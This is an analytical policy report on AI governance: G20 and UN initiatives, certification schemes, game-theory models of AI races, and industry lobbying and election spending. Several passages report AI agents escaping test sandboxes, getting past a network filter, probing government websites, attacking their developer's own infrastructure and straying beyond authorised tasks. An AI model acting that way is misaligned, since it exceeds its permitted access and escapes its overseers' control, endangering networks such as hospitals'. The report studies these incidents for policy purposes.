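The United States used its G20 presidency to argue for less regulation. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). American officials also warned against an "FDA for AI", which would require a regulator to approve AI products before sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. They said it would delay new products and undermine innovation (IANS, *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20*, 2026).

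The next day every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding Carolina Principles, which contain less than Washington had asked for. Under the adopted text, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and reserve new regulation for problems that existing law can't adequately handle. They should also "preserve national sovereignty" over new technologies, while remaining free to take part in international discussions. The text has no clause calling on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that it does.

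The American position has some merit. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, and duplicate rules could delay useful software, including software that finds security flaws. But no medical or banking regulator supervises the sandbox where a developer tests a hacking agent, and agents that escape from tests are surely a novel problem. Burnham could therefore present his compact as the gap-filling that the principles permit. He would have had some support in Chapel Hill, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged officials to set up safety tests for AI, as The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting* reports.

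If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles in Miami, as planned, Britain will take over the G20 just after its members have promised to regulate AI lightly and keep regulation under national control. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments refer to its agreed language when they act domestically. A minister who opposed joining a stricter coalition could quote the principles to colleagues. China gave up very little by signing, since the text leaves it free to create its own AI organisation.

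### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

Countries without frontier AI developers have a formal voice at the United Nations. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an expert panel and an annual meeting of governments, both limited to non-military AI. China had proposed a separate organisation a month earlier.

| | Mandate | Members | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | Yearly reports on the evidence about AI's risks, opportunities and effects | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Advice only | The General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 |
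| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (UN) | Exchange of experience and discussion of cooperation | All UN member states, with companies and civil society taking part | None over governments or companies | The Assembly scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China's proposal) | Coordination of rules and standards, and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries | Governments that choose to join | Dependent on a founding agreement | Still a proposal when Xi Jinping promoted it at APEC in late 2025 |

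The panel could help a coalition by giving governments an account of the evidence that doesn't come from an AI company or a rival state. But it can't inspect a laboratory or require one to report an accident. It covers only non-military AI, which excludes the operations of cyber commands, and the UN discusses how states should behave in cyberspace through a separate process. The Assembly approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The vote shows that Washington can be nearly alone on AI governance without having to change its policy.

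China's proposal instead appeals to countries' need for access to AI. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A government in Africa or South-East Asia may care more about access to good models than about slowing their development, and it has little reason to enforce standards that Britain and the EU wrote without it. If the middle powers offer only obligations, such countries may prefer an organisation in Shanghai that offers technology.

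Two rival groups of countries could adopt incompatible standards, and a developer that failed one group's tests could sell to the other. The UN avoids that problem by including everyone, but its new bodies may lack the money or authority to change what developers do. British officials could reduce the risk of a split by letting developing countries help write AISI's standards and giving them early access to defensive tools. Burnham has taken a small step by offering AISI's expertise to other governments.

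### How certification could bind outsiders

Countries outside a coalition will have more reason to follow its rules if staying out costs them something. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to arrange this, called jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would work roughly as follows:

1. Members agree on minimum standards for how a government must supervise civilian AI, for example through licences, tests and liability for harm.
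2. An international organisation audits each government against the standards. National regulators remain responsible for individual companies.
3. A government that passes receives a certificate, which it can lose if its supervision lapses.
4. Members ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose supply chains involve AI. They may also stop exporting inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries.
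5. The organisation can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that continued to trade freely with an outsider would risk its own certificate.

The fifth step matters because every member would otherwise be tempted to let the others bear the cost of the ban. With it in place, a start-up that moved to Dubai to escape British tests might be unable to sell to Europe or Japan, and data centres in Dubai might no longer be able to buy chips. Dubai would then have a commercial reason to adopt the standards.

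Trager and his colleagues modelled their proposal on organisations that already assess governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose supervision is inadequate. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes it harder for their banks to do business abroad. These systems work well on countries that need American airports or dollars, but a coalition of middle powers would be trying to use the same method on the United States.

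Like the certificates in the Toda Peace Institute's plan, these measures would do little about open-weight models already in circulation. Their main benefit for cyber risk would come if the threat of losing sales persuaded governments to test models before release and supervise laboratories properly.

### What the coalition could withhold

The middle powers control several parts of the chip supply chain that AI developers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the equipment for chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips. Acting together, these suppliers could slow AI development anywhere in the world.

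Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would find it very hard to act together. Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor the G20, and China would object to any organisation that certified it as a state. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all depend on American military protection. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington some legal control over where they go. The Netherlands is also reluctant to lose business, and The National reports opposition there to a new American measure that would further restrict China's access to chips. A Dutch government that resists limits on sales to China would probably resist a ban on sales to the United States even more.

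The coalition is weakest in computing power. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters. A British hospital would be in trouble immediately if it lost access to American cloud services, whereas a ban on memory chips would take months to hurt an American developer with data centres already built. The ban would also raise the price of computing for the coalition's own companies. Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks Britain could gain leverage by building many more data centres and developing open-weight models. That might help in several years, but without strong safeguards the models would add to the problem the coalition was trying to solve.

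Access to the European market is the most usable form of pressure, since the European Union has about 450 million people and an existing AI law. But a complete ban on uncertified American AI would seriously harm Europeans. Their banks would lose some of the best tools for finding flaws in their software. Almost any modern product might also have some AI in its supply chain, so customs officials would need a much narrower definition than the original proposal's.

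### Whether Washington and Beijing would comply

The United States would very probably retaliate against a broad ban. The Star reports that the Trump administration has already used tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to relax digital rules that big American technology companies dislike. The export controls that halted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 also applied to close allies. The controls were apparently meant to keep powerful hacking tools from adversaries, not as a trade reprisal, but allies learned how quickly Washington could cut them off. American negotiators could also quote a second text from Chapel Hill, in which the G20 ministers agreed that standards should avoid "unnecessary obstacles to international trade", and Britain would then have to argue that its restrictions were necessary.

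China has less to lose from exclusion, because American and Dutch controls already deny it the best chips and chipmaking machines. A coalition could threaten to withhold servicing and older equipment, but Beijing could respond by restricting rare earths. Certification might interest China more as an opportunity. If Chinese developers could sell freely in Europe after passing a test, Beijing might accept the standards on paper and let auditors interview its regulators. The auditors would have to decide whether those regulators could really stop a company the Communist Party wanted to help. And if China obtained a certificate while the United States refused to apply, the United States would press Britain and Japan hard to leave the coalition.

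A smaller version has a better chance. Members could apply the standards only to AI bought by governments, hospitals, banks and power companies. A developer that wanted those contracts would have to let AISI or a similar institute test its models before release, and report serious incidents to every member within a fixed time. American companies already give AISI early access, so many might accept these conditions to win the contracts, even if Washington disliked the principle. They could also comply without their government's certificate, which avoids the most provocative part of Trager's design.

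The members could start exchanging incident reports before any of this was ready. If a developer told the Australian government that its agents had entered a health database, British and Canadian hospitals with the same software could check their own systems that day. The United States and China could join later and would have some reason to, because they use much of the same software.

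## Whether the race is one that neither side can afford to leave

Each of the four views depends on a guess about incentives, namely whether Washington would slow its AI development if Beijing were certain to do so, or would use the chance to pull further ahead. A government that would pull ahead is in a prisoner's dilemma, the puzzle that Axios applied to the companies. A government that would slow down is in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if both keep to their posts, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, so each will leave his post for a hare only if he doesn't trust the other to stay.

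In a stag hunt, a treaty only has to convince each government that the other will comply. That is much less than it must do in a prisoner's dilemma, where it has to change what a government gains by cheating.

### How shared danger changes the game

The payoffs in this example are illustrative. Two rivals each choose to race or to show restraint. In the first version, racing is safe. In the other two, if one or both sides race, there is a chance of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 20.

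| What happens | Payoff to one side, no danger | 5% chance of disaster | 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | -1 | -2 |

If racing carries no risk of disaster, each side scores one point more by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both sides therefore race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A 5% chance of disaster lowers a racer's average payoff by one point, which cancels the gain from racing while the rival holds back. At 10%, a side that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

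If the rival restrains with probability p, restraint is worth 3p - 2(1 - p) and racing is worth 2p - (1 - p), so restraint is better when p is above 50%. With a 20% chance of disaster, that threshold falls to 25%, so greater danger reduces the trust that restraint requires. But a side that is certain its rival will race still loses less by racing too (-1 against -2). More danger doesn't change this because, in this example, disaster is just as likely whether that side races or restrains.

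Both sides also have to believe in the danger. If Beijing put the chance of disaster at 10% and Washington put it at 2%, Washington would expect a payoff of 3.6 from racing alone and would still face a dilemma. Trump's enthusiasm for the technology suggests this is a real obstacle.

Verification helps in both games. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of catching a secret racer early enough to start racing itself, which turns the contest into a mutual race. In the version without danger, cheating is then worth 2.5, the average of 4 and 1, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Any chance of detection above one in three would be enough to make cheating the worse choice. In the version with a 10% chance of disaster, the trust a side needs falls from 50% to about 17%, because detection reduces both the honest side's exposure and the cheat's gain. Verification doesn't help if inspectors discover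 the cheating only after the cheat has won.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, but each chooses its own level of safety, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with safety at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

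The winning team values its success at 1, and every team values a disaster at 0. A losing team values a rival's success somewhere from 0 to 1, depending on the "enmity" between teams. At zero enmity, it values the rival's success as much as its own, and at full enmity, no more than a disaster. Each team lowers its safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, when natural differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

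| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | half | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | full | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | half | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | full | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here and, more surprisingly, so does more information. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of safety for every situation, including those in which cutting corners is unnecessary because it would win anyway. A team that learns it is weak knows that it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it must cut safety to stay in front. A leader that can see it is far ahead will be careful, but close races are common enough that sharing this information still raises the danger overall.

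There are exceptions. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private. If teams know only their own strength and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

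The result concerns information about who is ahead, so it is not an argument against inspections. An inspector can confirm that a laboratory is keeping to a limit, which gives its rivals a reason to keep to theirs, without revealing how good its best model is. AISI's published scores help defenders prepare, but unlike such an inspection, they also show every developer how close its competitors are.

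The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader advances to a certain distance ahead of safety research, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so equally rational pairs of firms could behave quite differently depending on what each firm expects of its rival.

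Openness makes a mutual slowdown easier to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break the slowdown. The same would apply to a government whose laboratories kept their best models for internal use. Fudenberg and Koh study profit-seeking firms, though they think their results might extend to the United States and China. The disaster in their model is also far worse than the Hugging Face attack, after which everyone involved stayed in business. Cyber accidents as small as that attack may not be frightening enough to produce a slowdown without outside pressure.

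### Whether fear of catastrophe stops a race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and argues that this undermines the case for racing. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, as MAIM's proposers also argue. A system that strong would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even a successful project would give a few people enormous power over their own country. The paper concludes that winning the race is much less attractive than it looks, and that both governments should prefer that nobody races.

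Katzke and Futerman call the resulting game a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs, read in the order their text requires, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With those payoffs, a government should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will. This is why they say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

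They also give an example in which a rational government races. Suppose Washington thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it first, which Washington considers just as bad. Washington would then build it. If inspections could reduce the 20% to 5%, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tan studies rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Each will suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm counts equally against deploying and waiting and cancels out, which leaves the fear of coming second. Tan describes a "suicide region", in which rational competitors deploy even though they expect to end up worse off, and finds that the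 region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He expects smaller disasters to do little to deter rivals, because the winner would still get the full prize.

The invented payoffs show a simple version of this result, since racing was better by one point at every level of danger when the rival was certain to race. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate, whereas Katzke and Futerman ask what happens if that can be prevented. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the United States and China can still convince each other to hold back.

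The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no danger. If each racer independently had a 10% chance of causing the disaster, two racers would together have a 19% chance. A government whose rival raced would then get -2.8 from racing and -2 from holding back, so it would do better to hold back. Tan's result is most convincing for a single system that either destroys everyone or makes its owner supreme, and less convincing for cyber accidents, because each careless laboratory is a separate source of them.

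*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether a country should race depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a country that pauses may still win, with less risk. Suppose two evenly matched rivals are competing for a winner-takes-all prize, with little uncertainty about the outcome. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both countries race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each pauses regardless of what the other does. When one country is clearly ahead, there is also a range in which the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it.

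A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Besides warning about disaster, governments could therefore discourage racing by promising the loser a share. Tan also recommends sharing the prize, along with making developers pay for the harm they cause.

These figures depend on the 15% assumption, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues infer from open letters, polls and new safety institutes that governments increasingly fear losing control. But their examples of government action come mostly from 2023 and 2024, and US policy has since moved towards lighter regulation.

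### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict when everyone knows who is ahead, since the leader in their model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

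The change doesn't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a player who expects the others to race will race in both games. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether Anthropic would stop if it were confident that OpenAI and the Chinese developers would too, and so far the only evidence is statements. Its chief executive's support for coordinated pacing suggests a stag hunt, but a company can gain goodwill by offering to stop on a condition it doesn't expect anyone to meet.

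The pauses that followed in the summer are better evidence, because they cost something:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
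- In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced this to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.
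- OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Both companies showed restraint without waiting for a treaty or for China. A simple prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain this, because in that model a player never gains by holding back alone. The companies themselves probably bore much of the risk. OpenAI's agents had attacked its own infrastructure, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a hostile Congress. Tan's liability proposal relies on this kind of harm, which doesn't cancel out between competitors because it falls more heavily on the careless company than on its rivals.

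The pauses are also hard to reconcile with his prediction about smaller disasters, at least in the short run. But they covered only particular activities for a few weeks, and by 1 December AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that pauses to fix its safeguards is still in the race. The episode shows that leading developers can tolerate a short delay on their own, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a long one.

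### What each government is racing for

The models assume that both countries have the same goal. American officials have often spoken as if this were true. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) don't think China is visibly running the same race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Beijing doesn't talk in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a Chinese effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

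They add that Washington has itself been inconsistent, since it relaxed its controls enough to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The newer rule on overseas data centres shows that Washington can also tighten controls.

Their evidence about China is mostly other scholars' reading of what Beijing says and does openly, which can't rule out a secret programme. Some Chinese companies do want to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a plan to reach it, backed by more than $53 billion. Although a company's plan isn't a national strategy, the Chinese government could build on it if it later decided to pursue superintelligence.

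China's clearest success so far is in getting people to use its models. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and handled about two-thirds of the text processed for users in the developing world. These figures cover only one marketplace and leave out companies that buy directly from American developers. Still, they fit Xi Jinping's emphasis on spreading access to AI better than they fit a secret rush to build superintelligence.

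If the two governments do want different things, the same limit will hurt one more than the other. If Beijing mainly wants its models in factories and phones around the world, a cap on the largest training runs would hurt the United States more, while a ban on releasing capable open-weight models would hurt China more. Negotiators could trade one limit for the other, which they couldn't do if both countries wanted only to be first.

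Mistaken beliefs about the prize can still start a race. In a stag hunt, an American government that wrongly thinks China is racing will start racing, which gives China a reason to follow. *Against racing to AGI*, which shares two authors with the paper by Rendall and colleagues, similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### Accidents and offensive tools

If a laboratory tests hacking agents carelessly and they break into a hospital, all it has gained is the time it saved on precautions. Both governments want to avoid such accidents, so quick precautions such as sealing a test network are worth taking whatever the rival does. Trust matters more for precautions that cause long delays. If American developers suspended all tests of hacking agents for six months, they would fall behind competitors who carried on, and American hospitals would still be exposed to those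 competitors' accidents. Washington might accept that delay if Chinese developers accepted it too, which makes this part of the problem a stag hunt.

Offensive tools are different because they are meant to harm someone else. An intelligence agency gains from having a model that can break into foreign networks if its rival has one too, because it can keep up, and gains even more if its rival has given one up. These payoffs resemble those in the version of the example without shared danger. The danger becomes shared again if criminals steal the model or its agents escape, but an agency that trusts its own security will give those risks little weight. Offensive tools are also less likely to be detected than a giant data centre. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about agreement on superintelligence, but would leave automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements.

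The same model can serve both purposes, so it matters what an agreement restricts. A limit on how well any model may hack would take away the spies' tools, so the dilemma would apply to it. Rules on how laboratories contain and monitor their tests would not affect those tools, and both governments could follow such rules out of self-interest if each had some evidence that the other was doing so. They have little such evidence yet. According to Yang, the incident channel announced in September was then just an open line between Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical staff to support it.

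## How far industry money and competition have weakened national rules

Washington can't promise Beijing that American laboratories will contain their tests unless it can make them do so, and the same is true of Beijing and Chinese laboratories. Any agreement on AI cyber risk, from an incident channel to a cap on training, would apply to companies through national law. In the United States and Europe, AI companies spend heavily to shape that law, and many argue that strict rules would let China take the lead.

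Industry influence isn't always harmful, since a developer may persuade a legislature to drop an unworkable clause. Regulatory capture is a narrower term for industry steering rules toward its own interests and away from the public's. Anyone alleging it has to show that the result was bad for the public and that the industry caused it. Letters, votes and veto messages record what companies asked for and what reasons officials gave, but they rarely show what changed an official's mind.

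### How companies influence a law

Companies and their owners can pay for election advertisements that help friendly candidates and hurt unfriendly ones. Lobbyists then meet the winners and their staff, propose wording for rules and warn of side effects.

Expertise also gives the companies an advantage. Few congressional offices employ anyone who has trained a frontier model, so they may have to ask a developer whether a proposed test would work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this knowledge gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the reasons AI is prone to capture. People also move between government and industry (the "revolving door"). Former officials who join a company know whom to contact in government, and current officials who hope for an industry job may not want to offend a future employer.

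Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about and which remedies they consider, is harder to see. If legislators believe their main task is to beat China, a company may never need to lobby against a particular safety clause.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and others who work on AI policy. Most interviewees were American, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each one a list of ways to influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

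Interviewees identified agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. They pointed to industry funding of academic research in ten interviews and to companies' control over what outsiders know about their systems in nine. One interviewee said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had.

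These numbers reflect what a small group of informed people noticed in early 2024. They don't measure how much any channel changed a law, and they are now dated. Only four interviews treated donations as an important channel, but the first big AI election fund appeared 18 months later.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI law and three international AI summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count is useful evidence of what companies say in public, but articles about political fights are likely to contain a lot of lobbying, and an argument can appear often without persuading anyone.

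### What the companies declare

US lobbying disclosures give firmer numbers. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three main filings total only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting rules, which also make Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the other two.

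The table uses the lower figures. The figures for Meta come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), the figures for Apple from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), and the figures for the first half of the year from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | January–June 2026 ($ million) | July–September 2026 ($ million) |
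|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | 5.9 |
| Apple | – | 3.1 |
| Nvidia | – | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 3.53 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.22 | 1.53 |
| Google | about 6.5 | – |
| Microsoft | about 5 | – |

These amounts are tiny for such companies. Nvidia, which is worth about $6 trillion, spent less on lobbying in its record quarter than a contested congressional primary can cost. The totals also cover everything a company lobbies on, including tariffs, children's safety and electricity prices. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a declared expense doesn't prove that lobbying changed any decision, and that listing a subject doesn't show which side the company took.

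OpenAI's list shows how much that second warning matters. The company lobbied on cyber evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. That protection could help laboratories warn each other about escaped agents or agree to slow down, but it could also help a few large companies coordinate in ways that hurt their customers.

The sums are larger in Brussels. La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* (2026) reports that 23 technology companies declared annual lobbying budgets totalling €73 million, nearly 58 per cent more than in 2020. Meta declared more than €10 million of that. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, produced the figures by adding up entries of at least €1 million in the EU's transparency register. The figures probably understate the total. The campaigners complain that the register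 has no effective penalties for wrong figures, according to Swissinfo's *Tecnológicas, banca y energía, las industrias que más invierten en influir* (2026).

Access to officials may matter more than lobbying budgets. Google, Apple and Amazon each have more meetings with European Parliament and Commission officials than any European company does, according to a Financial Times analysis described in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

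### The 2026 midterms as a test

The congressional elections of November 2026 tested the influence of AI money more publicly. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules and preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws, while Public First wanted stricter safeguards.

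| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the Andreessen and Horowitz donations. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. The exact sums are uncertain, because an independent tracker cited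 by Stan counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the networks' combined total.

Leading the Future won about 85 per cent of its races and Public First about 59 per cent. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that the industry's money worked better. A fund that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who have an even chance should expect 42 winners, even if its advertisements don't change a single vote. To measure the effect of the money, one would have to compare these candidates with similar ones who didn't receive it.

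The AI groups had less success in close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. A committee linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Her loss is also a poor measure of the money's influence, because Democrats did well across the country that night.

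A fund may still gain from backing a candidate who was going to win anyway, because the winner is more likely to take its calls. Access is especially useful for blocking laws, since opponents can try to stop a bill in the House, in the Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes, or when it reaches the president for signature. But backing a candidate doesn't guarantee agreement. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds with more than $2 million in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, yet he came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

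#### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's side got Bores's defeat but not a nominee who opposed AI regulation. It is unclear whether its money decided the race, since the other side spent nearly twice as much.

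A defeat like this could still deter other legislators. A state senator considering an AI bill will notice that the last well-known sponsor attracted $8 million of hostile advertising when he ran for Congress. She may doubt that a rival network would rescue her, and she can avoid the risk by working on something else. The industry would need to make an example of only a few people. The effect would be very hard to measure because it would consist mainly of bills that nobody introduced.

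Some of the visible evidence points the other way. The attack on Bores mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said legislators would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending, according to the syndicated report in NDTV Profit.

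The appeal to competition with China also did badly. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said "beat China" had not resonated where the party needed it to. But much of the anger was about data centres and electricity bills, and a legislator elected on those issues has a mandate to make developers pay for power, not to inspect their hacking tests.

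Super PACs also account for only some of the political money from people with AI interests. Miller and colleagues put Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, spent more than $445 million on the election. These donors also care about taxes and many other issues, so not all of this money can be counted as spending against AI rules, but a politician who wants their support will know what they think of regulation.

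### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first major American attempt to regulate frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers over catastrophic harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

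OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm all publicly opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that state rules could drive talent out of California and that protecting America's lead required federal policy instead. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom's veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. That objection is fair for hacking models, which can be dangerous even when small. He had also worried publicly about a chilling effect on the state's AI industry. It is plausible that lobbying tipped his decision, but this remains an inference.

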